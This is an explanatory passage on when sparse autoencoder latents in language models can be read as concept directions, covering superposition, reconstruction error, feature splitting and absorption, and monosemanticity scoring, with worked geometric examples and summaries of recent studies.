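# When sparse autoencoder features can be treated as concept directions: feature correspondence, bounded cross-talk and reconstruction error

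## Activations, concepts and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It takes the vector that a layer of a language model, for example, produces for one word and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many people then treat each direction as a single concept, so that one direction stands for Arabic script and another for refusing a request. Whether this interpretation is correct depends partly on geometry.

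### Activations and the linear picture

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, each layer outputs a list of $d$ numbers, often hundreds or thousands. This list is the activation $x$, which one can picture as an arrow in $d$-dimensional space.

Individual entries of $x$ (neurons, in many layers) are usually poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a unit is called polysemantic. A monosemantic unit would respond to only one concept.

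A more hopeful view is that concepts correspond to directions in the space, which need not line up with its entries. Suppose that $N$ underlying properties of the text generate the activation by simple addition:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i w_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ on this token, zero if the concept is absent, and $w_i$ is the concept's direction, a vector of length 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the strengths may depend on the text in nonlinear ways, and only the last step, from strengths to activation, is linear. A concept is harder to define. The paper considers three definitions and provisionally uses properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. The mathematics only requires that a concept be one of the $N$ properties in the sum, whether or not anyone has a word for it.

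Most concepts are absent from most text. Arabic script, for instance, made up 0.13% of the training tokens in the study by Bricken and colleagues. Nearly all the $s_i$ are therefore zero on any one token, which is what "sparse" means. There are also presumably far more concepts than dimensions. Storing more than $d$ concepts in $d$ dimensions is called superposition. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so the concept directions in superposition cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

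### Three concepts in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has $d = 2$ and $N = 3$. Three arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular, and one can say exactly how badly they must miss. Each direction lies along a line through the origin. Three such lines cut a half-turn of 180° into three gaps, so the smallest gap is at most 60°, and two of the directions must have a cosine of at least 1/2 in absolute value. The best arrangement spaces the arrows evenly, 120° apart:

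$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866)$$

The inner product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals the cosine of the angle between them when both have length 1. Here it is −0.5 for every pair. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the full table of these inner products the interference matrix, and describes how its off-diagonal entries grow as a network packs more concepts into each dimension.

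One way to read the strengths back is to take the inner product of $x$ with each $w_i$ and set negative values to zero. With only concept 1 present at strength 1, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. With concepts 1 and 2 both present at strength 1, the inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the readings identify the right two concepts but at half their true strength. With all three present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and $x$ is the zero vector, so every reading is 0. Overlap therefore does more harm the more often concepts occur together.

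Because the three arrows sum to zero, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same activation, so no method can distinguish them from $x$ alone. Choosing the answer with fewer nonzero entries gives (1, 1, 0), but this relies on the plausible assumption that the sparser answer is the correct one.

Networks learn arrangements like this. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were dense, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $d$, so in high-dimensional spaces the overlap can be far smaller than 1/2, but some overlap is unavoidable once $N$ exceeds $d$.

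### What an SAE computes

An SAE tries to split the sum back into its terms, using a large collection of activations but no list of concepts. It has $n$ units, called latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. (Many papers use "features" to mean latents, concepts, or both.) Each latent $k$ has an encoder vector $a_k$ and a decoder direction $u_k$, each with $d$ entries.

The encoder acts first. It subtracts a fixed learned vector $b$ from the activation, takes the inner product with each encoder vector, and adds a learned offset $c_k$. A nonlinear function then turns most of the results into zeros. The classic choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

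$$z_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_k \cdot (x - b) + c_k\big)$$

The numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$ together are the code. TopK, the main alternative, keeps the $k$ largest values (here $k$ is a count, not the index of a latent) and sets the others to zero; the version in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) applies a ReLU and then TopK. A third option, JumpReLU, gives every latent its own learned threshold and zeroes whatever falls below it. The decoder then builds the reconstruction by adding up decoder directions in proportion to the code:

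$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k u_k$$

Training adjusts all these vectors to make a loss small. For the ReLU version the loss on one activation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} |z_k|$$

The first term is the squared length of the activation error, $x - \hat{x}$. The second penalises activity in the code, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. Researchers normally fix the length of every decoder vector $u_k$ at 1. Without that constraint, an SAE could lower the penalty by halving the code and doubling the decoder vectors, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

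Ideally, the penalty would apply to the number of active latents, whose average over inputs is L0, the usual measure of sparsity. The sum of absolute values is used instead because gradient-based training can handle it. This penalty also shrinks all positive values towards zero, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. A TopK SAE needs no penalty because its L0 is $k$ by construction.

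In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the smallest Qwen3 language model they studied, at L0 targets of 80 and 160. With 65,000 latents and a target of 80, roughly one latent in 800 is active on a typical token. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE had 16 million latents.

### A reconstruction by hand

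Take the three directions in the plane and give an SAE three latents with $u_k = a_k = w_k$, $b = 0$ and every offset $c_k = -0.2$. Let the activation be $x = (2,\ 0.3)$, which is concept 1 at strength 2 plus a little noise. The encoder's three results before the ReLU are

- latent 1: $2.00 - 0.2 = 1.80$
- latent 2: $-1.00 + 0.26 - 0.2 = -0.94$
- latent 3: $-1.00 - 0.26 - 0.2 = -1.46$

After the ReLU, the code is (1.8, 0, 0), so one latent is active and the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (1.8,\ 0)$. The activation error is (0.2, 0.3), with squared length 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is 0.13 + 0.18 = 0.31. This example also shows shrinkage, since the loss on this input is lowest at $z_1 = 1.95$, slightly below the true strength of 2.

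An activation error of 0.13 means little without a yardstick. The usual one is the error of a lazy reconstruction that always outputs the mean activation $\bar{x}$. The ratio is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a data set. Zero is perfect and 1 is no better than the mean. Some papers report the fraction explained, which is one minus this number. If the three concepts in the toy case are equally common and equally strong, the mean is zero (ignoring the noise), and the input above contributes 0.13 against a squared length of 4.09, or about 3%.

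The reconstruction is much worse for an input with two concepts. For $x = 2w_1 + 2w_2 = (1,\ 1.732)$, the code is (0.8, 0.8, 0). The right latents fire, but at 0.8 instead of 2, and the squared error is 1.44, or 36% of the input's squared norm of 4.

Values in real networks cover a similar range. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports an unexplained fraction of 0.06 at the first layer of a language model and 0.53 at layer 22, so an SAE can miss over half the variance in a layer. These figures come from a narrow sample, the study's own task prompts, and may not hold for general text.

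### Why a latent has two vectors

Unlike the toy SAE, trained SAEs use different vectors to detect a concept and to reconstruct it. In a comment published with the 2023 paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported a median cosine of only 0.5 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent, which is an angle of 60°.

To reconstruct well, the decoder vector $u_k$ should point in the concept's direction. To detect well, the encoder vector $a_k$ should give a large result when the concept is present and a result near zero when some other concept is, so the best $a_k$ may point in a different direction from the concept. In the plane example, we can replace the first two encoder vectors with $a_1 = (1,\ 0.577)$ and $a_2 = (0,\ 1.155)$ and drop the offsets. Then $a_1$ is perpendicular to $w_2$, and $a_2$ is perpendicular to $w_1$. The earlier encoder gave badly wrong values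 for the input $2w_1 + 2w_2$, but the new one gives exactly 2 and 2. Each new encoder vector is 30° away from its decoder direction, and the decoder is unchanged.

The tilt causes errors on other combinations. On $2w_1 + 2w_3$ the new $a_1$ gives exactly zero, so latent 1 does not activate although its concept is present at full strength. An encoder can work well on combinations that are common in its training data but poorly on rare ones. Bricken and colleagues observed a similar tilt in three latents that responded to different sorts of base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). Their decoder directions were close together, but their encoder vectors pointed further apart, which helped to keep the three distinct.

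Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) formalize the distinction in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* by giving each concept a representation vector, along which the network stores it, and a probe vector, which reads it out. Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of other concepts. It does not require a concept's own two vectors to be parallel, and Garg and colleagues construct cases in which they are almost perpendicular. Requiring both vectors to have length close to 1 rules out such cases, but SAE training usually fixes only the decoder's length. The latent's decoder vector, rather than its encoder vector, is therefore the candidate for the concept's direction $w_i$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, make the same choice for a similar reason, which is that a vector tuned for detection also reflects whatever it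 has to ignore.

### The hope of monosemantic latents

Much of the enthusiasm for SAEs goes back to 2023 work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 latents in detail. Its best-known latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of all tokens but 81% of those on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No single neuron tracked Arabic script nearly as well. The latent missed some Arabic tokens, including instances of the prefix "al-", on which a different latent fired. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their detailed examples for ease of analysis, and they take no position on whether networks are made of such units. Still, the result suggested that researchers could train larger SAEs on larger models and read off the concepts.

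Researchers label latents, usually by looking at the texts on which each latent is most active, though Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. Researchers also use latents to steer a model, which means changing the activation while the model runs in order to change what it writes. The simplest method adds a multiple of the decoder direction, giving $x + \alpha u_k$. Jørgensen and Hansen set the latent's value to a chosen $\alpha$, decode, and add the activation error back in. Since the decoder is linear, this gives $x + (\alpha - z_k)u_k$, which also moves the activation along $u_k$. With their labels, steering came close to a fine-tuning baseline on a standard benchmark but did worse than asking for the topic in the prompt. To push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests, He and colleagues used latents that were active on a sample refusal.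 Others treat the subspace spanned by several decoder directions as representing a broader topic, which they then measure or remove.

All of this depends on $u_k$ pointing in the right direction, but the training loss has no term for that. Training aims only for small error and few active latents. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, yet reveal no structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) raises a more ordinary problem, which is that reconstruction alone cannot separate two concepts that always occur together in the data. Zhao therefore treats an SAE as a "feature proposal" that still needs testing.

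People usually defend treating sparse autoencoder features as concept directions by assuming that each concept has its own latent, that latents respond little to other concepts, and that the reconstruction error is small. But even a latent $k$ that fires exactly when concept $i$ is present can have a decoder direction $u_k$ that differs from the concept's direction $w_i$.

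## One latent for each concept

Feature correspondence is a one-to-one map that gives every concept its own latent with at least some minimum response. People who rely on it usually want every concept to have a latent, no latent to represent two concepts, and no concept to be spread over several latents. An SAE can meet any two of these requirements without meeting the other, so each needs its own test.

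Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call the demands completeness, monosemanticity and non-redundancy. They want to be able to credit a model's output to individual latents without breaking those latents down further, and they call such a set of latents a basis of atomic interpretable units. They also require that no latent is dead (never fires) and that only a few latents fire on any one input. The limit on active latents keeps explanations short enough to use, since a reader couldn't use an explanation with a thousand terms even if every latent stood for exactly one concept.

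| Requirement | Meaning | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | every concept has a latent | activation error |
| Monosemanticity | no latent serves two concepts | how well a verbal description of a latent predicts its activity |
| Non-redundancy | no concept is spread over several latents | cosine between decoder directions |
| No dead latents | every latent fires on something | firing frequency |
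| Sparsity | few latents fire on one input | L0 |

These measurements are proxies, and activation error is an especially loose proxy for completeness. When it is small, the decoder directions can jointly reconstruct the activations, but some concepts may still lack their own latent.

Simple counting already limits what an SAE can achieve. With fewer latents than concepts, some concepts go without or some latents serve several. With more latents than concepts, some latents are dead or some concepts have several. All the requirements can hold together only if the number of latents $n$ equals the number of concepts $N$, and nobody knows $N$ for a real model. (A bare one-to-one map is more lenient, since it allows spare latents.)

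### What fixes the list of concepts

Human labels are the easiest source for a list of concepts. Researchers take texts tagged with categories such as parts of speech or news topics and check whether latents correspond to the tags. This gives a definite answer for every tag, but the answer depends on who chose the tags and how fine-grained they are.

In Bricken et al. (2023), an SAE with 512 latents had one for the word "the" in mathematical prose. An SAE with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Either the wide SAE split one concept in two, or the narrow SAE merged two concepts into one. Bricken et al. leaned towards thinking that the true concepts are finer still. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the true concepts are more likely "the", "mathematical prose" and "topology",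 and that the wide SAE used its extra latents for frequent combinations of them. A set of tags cannot settle this, because one can write tags to suit either view.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) propose a criterion that needs no labels. They start from the sum $x = \sum_i s_i w_i$ and assume that at most $K$ concepts are present in any input. They define a dictionary as a set of directions and a rule that assigns each input a non-negative code. Its size is the number of directions, and its description length is the largest number of directions it uses on any one input. Many dictionaries can reproduce the same activations, and Peng and colleagues ask which are economical.

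By their theorem, no dictionary of any size has a shorter description length than the true one, and any dictionary with fewer directions must use at least $2K$ of them on some input. A dictionary is Pareto-efficient if no other is better in size or description length without being worse in the other. So a Pareto-efficient dictionary is either the true one or a smaller one that needs at least twice as many directions on some input.

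Suppose that the plane holds three concepts, east $(1,\ 0)$, north $(0,\ 1)$ and northeast $(0.71,\ 0.71)$, and that only one occurs at a time, so $K = 1$. The true dictionary has three directions and uses one per input. If we delete northeast, the other two directions still reproduce every activation, but a northeast input now needs both of them, which doubles its description length. Northeast therefore belongs on the list of concepts even if nobody has named it.

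The theorem needs strong conditions:

- The activations must equal the sum exactly, with no noise.
- No combination of up to $2K$ directions may come close to cancelling out. Formally, the combined vector must be at least $\gamma$ times as long as the vector of its coefficients, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. The three arrows at 120° in the earlier example fail this as soon as two concepts can occur together, because the arrows sum to zero.
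- Every set of $K$ concepts must occur together somewhere in the inputs, without any others, and in sufficiently varied proportions.

The last condition is the least plausible for real text, because most combinations of a few dozen concepts never occur and some concepts imply others, as "dog" implies "animal". The theorem is best read as describing an ideal case.

A second result by Peng and colleagues is closer to practice because it covers SAEs that have fewer latents than there are concepts and are trained on ordinary data. It assumes that the SAE uses the right sparsity $K$, that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that for any two concepts, each sometimes occurs without the other. Under these assumptions, an SAE with $n$ latents approximately recovers each concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts ranked below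 the $n$-th. If the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of guaranteed concepts grows like $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred times more latents guarantees only ten times more concepts. In simulations, the SAEs recovered a much larger share of concepts than the result guarantees.

If the theory is right, common concepts should recur across different SAEs. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the outputs of two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the decoder directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, gave directions with a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

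These results are evidence that SAE latents are not mostly arbitrary. But a match only required a cosine of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46°. That is far above the cosine of around 0.02 typical of two random directions in 3,072 dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. SAEs with the same training loss can also make the same mistakes, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. And Peng and colleagues have not yet run these tests on the token-by-token activations inside a language model, where most people use SAEs.

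### Splitting and absorption

Suppose three concepts have perpendicular directions: pet $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, dog $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$ and cat $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$. Each has strength 1 when present. Assume at first that every text about pets is about either dogs or cats. Dog texts then have the activation $(1,\ 1,\ 0)$, and cat texts have $(1,\ 0,\ 1)$.

An SAE with the three true directions reconstructs both perfectly, with two active latents whose values sum to 2. An SAE with only two latents, whose directions are $(0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$ and $(0.71,\ 0,\ 0.71)$, also reconstructs both perfectly, with one active latent at 1.41. The two-latent SAE has a sparsity penalty about 30% lower and no more error, so training leads to this solution even if more latents are available. This is splitting, because the pet concept is spread over two latents and neither fires on all pet texts. The SAE fails non-redundancy, and also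 completeness, since pet has no latent of its own.

In this example, the dog latent fires on all dog texts and no others, so it would pass any test based on when it fires. But its decoder direction is 45° away from the dog concept's direction.

If we add some texts about pets in general, with activation $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$, the SAE can cover them with a third latent whose decoder direction is exactly $(1,\ 0,\ 0)$. With the encoder vector $(1,\ -1,\ -1)$, this latent has value 1 on the general texts and 0 on dog and cat texts, where the specific latents already supply the pet component. Only one latent fires on any text. This is absorption, in which a general latent does not fire where a specific one does. Someone who labels the third latent "pets" after reading its top texts will miss every text that mentions a dog. The pet concept is now spread over three latents, and the one that seems to represent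 it does not fire on most texts about pets. Non-redundancy fails again, and the latent also lacks the minimum strength that feature correspondence requires.

This SAE has as many latents as the true dictionary and uses fewer of them per text. The theorem on efficient dictionaries does not rule this out, because dog never occurs without pet, so the inputs lack some of the combinations that the theorem requires.

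Peng and colleagues found the same pattern in their SAEs for inputs beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 512 latents, a single latent fired on at least 88% of the inputs in each group. With 2,048 latents, the closest match to an "a" latent still fired on all of the "ah" group but on only 24% to 39% of the other three, each of which now had its own latent. With 131,072 latents, a general "a" latent reappeared alongside the specific ones and fired on at least 93% of every group. If the widest SAE's directions are taken as the true ones, the "ab" latent's direction in the 2,048-latent SAE was 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a", much like the mixture of dog and pet above.

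Their theory predicts the return of the general latent for concepts that imply one another. Across three hierarchies (letter prefixes, places and species), the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents recovered every level best on average. But width may not be the main cause. The dip in the middle disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest, which suggests that an overly tight sparsity limit caused it.

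Even a very wide SAE may get only the firing pattern right. If dog implies pet, then for any $\beta \ge 0$

$$s_{\text{pet}}\, w_{\text{pet}} + s_{\text{dog}}\, w_{\text{dog}} = (s_{\text{pet}} + \beta s_{\text{dog}})\, w_{\text{pet}} + s_{\text{dog}}\,(w_{\text{dog}} - \beta w_{\text{pet}})$$

Both sides give the same activation, with the same terms nonzero on each input. The dog direction can therefore shift along the pet direction without changing the error or which latents fire. For this reason, Peng and colleagues guarantee only that a latent in a hierarchy like this one fires on the right inputs, and make no claim about its direction.

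Absorption can be severe even in SAEs that reconstruct activations almost perfectly. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) trained several types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data and measured absorption on a first-letter benchmark by Chanin and colleagues. The mean score was 0.11 for TopK, 0.27 for ReLU and 0.55 for JumpReLU. The JumpReLU SAE explained 100.0% of the variance to one decimal place, compared with 99.3% for the TopK SAE.

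Till points out that an SAE can also give a latent to a frequent combination of concepts and leave a rare concept with none. Suppose an SAE has three latents and there are three perpendicular concepts, two of which often occur together in fixed proportions. The SAE can give each concept its own latent, or it can give latents to the two common concepts and their combination. With the loss defined earlier, strengths of 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.056 each time the pair occurs, while the missing latent raises it by 0.90 each time the rare concept occurs. Once the combination is about 16 times as common as the rare concept, the second option has the lower loss and completeness fails.

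Zhang and Wang describe another way a concept can end up in several latents, which they call sharding. Two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but different encoder vectors, and they fire in different places. In an SAE on a small language model, they found one latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The decoder directions had a cosine of 0.74, and the encoder vectors only 0.21. The latents fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Adding either decoder direction to activations where neither latent was active raised the score of the same target word in at least 15 of 18 prompts. On their reading, the two latents represent one concept in two contexts. But the directions are 42° apart, so the latents could also represent two related concepts with similar effects. The choice between these readings again depends on how finely the list of concepts is divided.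 Among all pairs with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired in largely separate places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fired almost only where the other did.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts do not seem to have the single direction assumed so far. In some language models, for instance, the days of the week lie around a circle, which spans a plane. A latent can represent at most one direction in that plane, so no single latent can give the direction of the whole concept.

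The number of latents needed for such a concept depends on how many may fire together. For a circle of radius 1 with a maximum allowed error of 0.1, if only one latent may fire, its direction must lie within 5.7° of the activation, so covering the full 360° takes 32 directions. If two may fire together, three directions spaced 120° apart are enough, because every point in the plane is a non-negative combination of two of them.

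Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of this. Let the concept have $D$ dimensions, let its activations have length $r$, and let at most $q$ latents fire for it at once. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ on every activation, the SAE needs at least

$$C \left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-q)/q}$$

directions, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. The formula applies when $q < D$. With $D = 5$ and $q = 1$, the exponent is 4, so cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the required number by 10,000. Once $q$ reaches $D$, the explosion disappears and $D$ perpendicular directions suffice. (The proof allows negative codes. With non-negative ones a few more directions are needed, as with the three arrows.) The exponential growth is therefore a result about codes that are too sparse for the concept.

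Standard training may produce such codes. If two perpendicular latents span the plane and an activation of length 1 lies halfway between them, its code is (0.71, 0.71) and its sparsity penalty is $1.41\lambda$. A third latent pointing at the activation would reduce the penalty to $\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with a spare latent and a small enough penalty, moving the spare latent into such a gap always lowers the loss. They argue that this process ends only when the latents cover the whole concept at a fine spacing, with one latent per activation.

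The proof considers one concept in isolation and gives each input its best possible code. In a real SAE, other concepts also use the spare latents and the encoder is imperfect, so the fragmentation could stop much earlier. TopK SAEs have no such penalty, although a small $k$ also limits how many latents can be active. As a remedy, Dalili and Mahdavi replace single decoder directions with small groups that fire together. On the GPT-2 layer mentioned above, this lowered the absorption score to 0.046, from 0.11 for the best standard SAE.

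Using 32 latents for one concept violates non-redundancy. Each latent may still look monosemantic, because it responds to only one small arc of the circle. Someone who inspected the latents one at a time could report 32 separate concepts without noticing that together they cover a circle.

### One concept in images and text

A concept can also have different directions in different kinds of input. Vision-language models such as CLIP turn images and captions into vectors in a shared space, but a photograph of a baseball game and the word "baseball" may not share a direction there. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and the text vectors of four such models, then looked for latents that fired together on matching pairs of photograph and caption.

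An image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine between their decoder directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55°. For a pair that responded to policemen, the angle was 60°. Pairs with higher correlations tended to have closer directions, but even above a correlation of 0.8 the typical pair was not aligned. Errors in the two SAEs may explain part of the angle, since Lee and colleagues had to estimate the true directions from the decoder directions. The two baseball latents may also represent slightly different things, since their correlation was only 0.67.

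If the gap is real, one SAE trained on both kinds of input will tend to split the concept between two latents. A reconstruction using a single latent halfway between the two baseball directions would miss 21% of the squared length of each, while one using two latents would miss nothing. Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE in which one latent fires at a time, that separate latents give the lowest error to leading order when concepts are very sparse and there are at least twice as many latents as concepts. Non-redundancy fails here because the concept has no single direction. Merging the two latents would restore the one-to-one map, but the resulting direction would be wrong for both images and text.

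### The geometry that each encoder assumes

Whether a latent can respond to only one concept also depends on the shape of the region where it can fire. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out this region for the common types of SAE.

A ReLU latent compares one inner product with a fixed threshold, so it fires on one side of a flat boundary. It can single out a concept only if the concept is linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary separates its activations from all others. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A TopK SAE ranks the latents by value to select which ones fire. If we ignore the offsets, doubling the activation doesn't change the ranking, so each latent fires in wedges that start at the origin. TopK therefore works for concepts that differ in angle. Its fixed L0 also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

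If three groups of activations lie on one ray from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3, no flat boundary can separate the middle group from the other two, so no ReLU latent can fire on it alone. A TopK latent fires within a wedge that contains either all three groups or none, so it cannot isolate the middle group either. In both cases monosemanticity fails because of the shape of the region where a latent can fire, and more training data would not help.

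Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points. They scored each latent by F1, which combines the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept with the share of the concept's points on which the latent fires. F1 equals 1 when both are perfect. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never more than 0.5 on one that a line could not. TopK was mediocre on both. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's dimension. On activations from an image model, the F1 scores of ReLU and JumpReLU varied considerably between classes of object. Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder based on distances instead of inner products, and it reached 1 on several classes.

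In these experiments a concept is a cluster of points, and only one concept is present at a time. In the additive picture, by contrast, a concept can have any strength and many concepts can be present at once. Groups at distances 1, 2 and 3 along a ray could then be a single concept at three strengths, and a latent that fires on all of them would be correct. How much the result matters for language models depends on how often distance from the origin distinguishes different concepts rather than different strengths of one concept. The result still counts against choosing between SAEs by error and sparsity alone. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls those two measures insufficient for judging how well an SAE extracts concepts.

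### Scoring monosemanticity on real models

Peng and colleagues give a clear example of a polysemantic latent. In one of their SAEs with 4,096 latents, a single latent fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. The SAE with 131,072 latents has separate latents for these three meanings. Finding such cases by hand is slow, so researchers automate the search.

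The usual method uses two language models. One reads texts on which a latent is strongly active and writes a description of the latent. The other, the judge, uses the description to predict the latent's activity on new texts. The description's score depends heavily on which new texts are chosen. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of all tokens, and the description mentions only Socrates. A random sample of texts will probably contain neither, so the judge predicts "does not fire" every time and the wrong description gets a perfect score.

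Zhang and Wang avoid this by showing the judge one text each from the low, middle and high ranges of the latent's activity and asking it to rank them by activity. Only the exact order counts, so guessing succeeds one time in six. They checked the method on 80 artificial latents by comparing the right description with one that swapped high and middle activity. Their score was higher for the right description in all 80 cases, while scores based only on whether a latent fires were higher for it in at most 22.

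They applied this to more than 600 SAEs and grouped the latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activity on an input. In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often, out of thousands, accounted for 7.8% of the activity. The judge found the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was about 6 percentage points for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant difference. The dominant latents were also more redundant, with 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (decoder cosine above 0.7) as the average active latent. So the latents that matter most in an explanation are, if anything, slightly worse than an average over the whole dictionary suggests.

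A low score may mean that the latent is polysemantic, that the description is poor, or that the judge misunderstood the description. Zhang and Wang acknowledge this and trust comparisons between groups more than the absolute numbers. They found a similar pattern in artificial data with known concepts and no judge, which makes it less likely that the judge produced the gap. A high score does not establish that the latent's decoder direction is right. The dog latent in the example above has a simple, accurate description, but its direction is off by 45°.

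Other scores use human labels. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, took the 80 most active units for each label and measured how many were common to all labels. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% among neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B and about 18% among the latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents. A wider SAE had less overlap. Even 18% is a lot if each latent should belong to one concept, although some of the shared latents may represent something unrelated to parts of speech.

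Fereidouni and colleagues consider overlap too crude, because a unit can respond to two labels at clearly different levels. Their alternative compares the whole distribution of a unit's activity under each label. With $C$ labels and distributions $f_1, \dots, f_C$, the score of one unit is

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(\bar f) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} H(f_c)}{\log_2 C}}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the distributions and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The score is 0 if the unit behaves the same way under all labels and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, the average was 0.405 for the model's own neurons, 0.621 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.680 for one with 65,000.

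Higher scores mean that a unit's activity better distinguishes the labels, which is a weaker property than monosemanticity. A latent whose activity is always near 2 on sports and always near 5 on business gets a perfect 1, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a 1 to any unit whose activity all falls under one label. This would include a latent that fires on a single token in the whole data set, which may inflate the scores of wide SAEs because they have many rare latents. The score does not account for concepts outside the label set.

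Fereidouni and colleagues also ran a more practical test by removing concepts. If each concept had its own latent, setting that latent to zero should remove the concept and leave everything else unchanged. When they zeroed the most relevant units, the SAE removed concepts more selectively than the model's own neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each unit's activity according to how strongly it indicated the target concept, the SAE did better in 38 of 40. The latents carried cleaner information about the concepts than the neurons did, but many still responded to several concepts.

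## How much latents must respond to other concepts

Some response to several concepts is unavoidable, because the concepts share too few dimensions. Leave aside the offset and the nonlinear function for now, and suppose that latent $k$ only takes the inner product of its encoder vector $a_k$ with the activation. Because the activation is a sum over concepts,

$$a_k \cdot x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,(a_k \cdot w_i)$$

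The number $a_k \cdot w_i$ is therefore the response of latent $k$ to concept $i$ per unit of strength. If the encoder vectors are the rows of a matrix $E$ and the concept directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, these numbers form the response matrix $D = EW$. In each row of $D$, one entry is the latent's response to its own concept, and the other entries are cross-talk.

Cross-talk differs from decoder overlap, the cosine between two decoder directions, because it depends on the encoder. It can also be asymmetric. In the plane example with tilted encoder vectors, latent 1 responds to concept 3 with −1, but if latent 3 keeps its original encoder vector, it responds to concept 1 with −0.5.

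### Storing a concept and reading it out

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often merge when they say that networks store concepts linearly. Linear representation is the claim, assumed so far, that an activation is a sum over concept directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that the activation's inner product with each concept's probe vector gives that concept's strength, up to a small tolerance $t$. The usual SAE relies on both claims.

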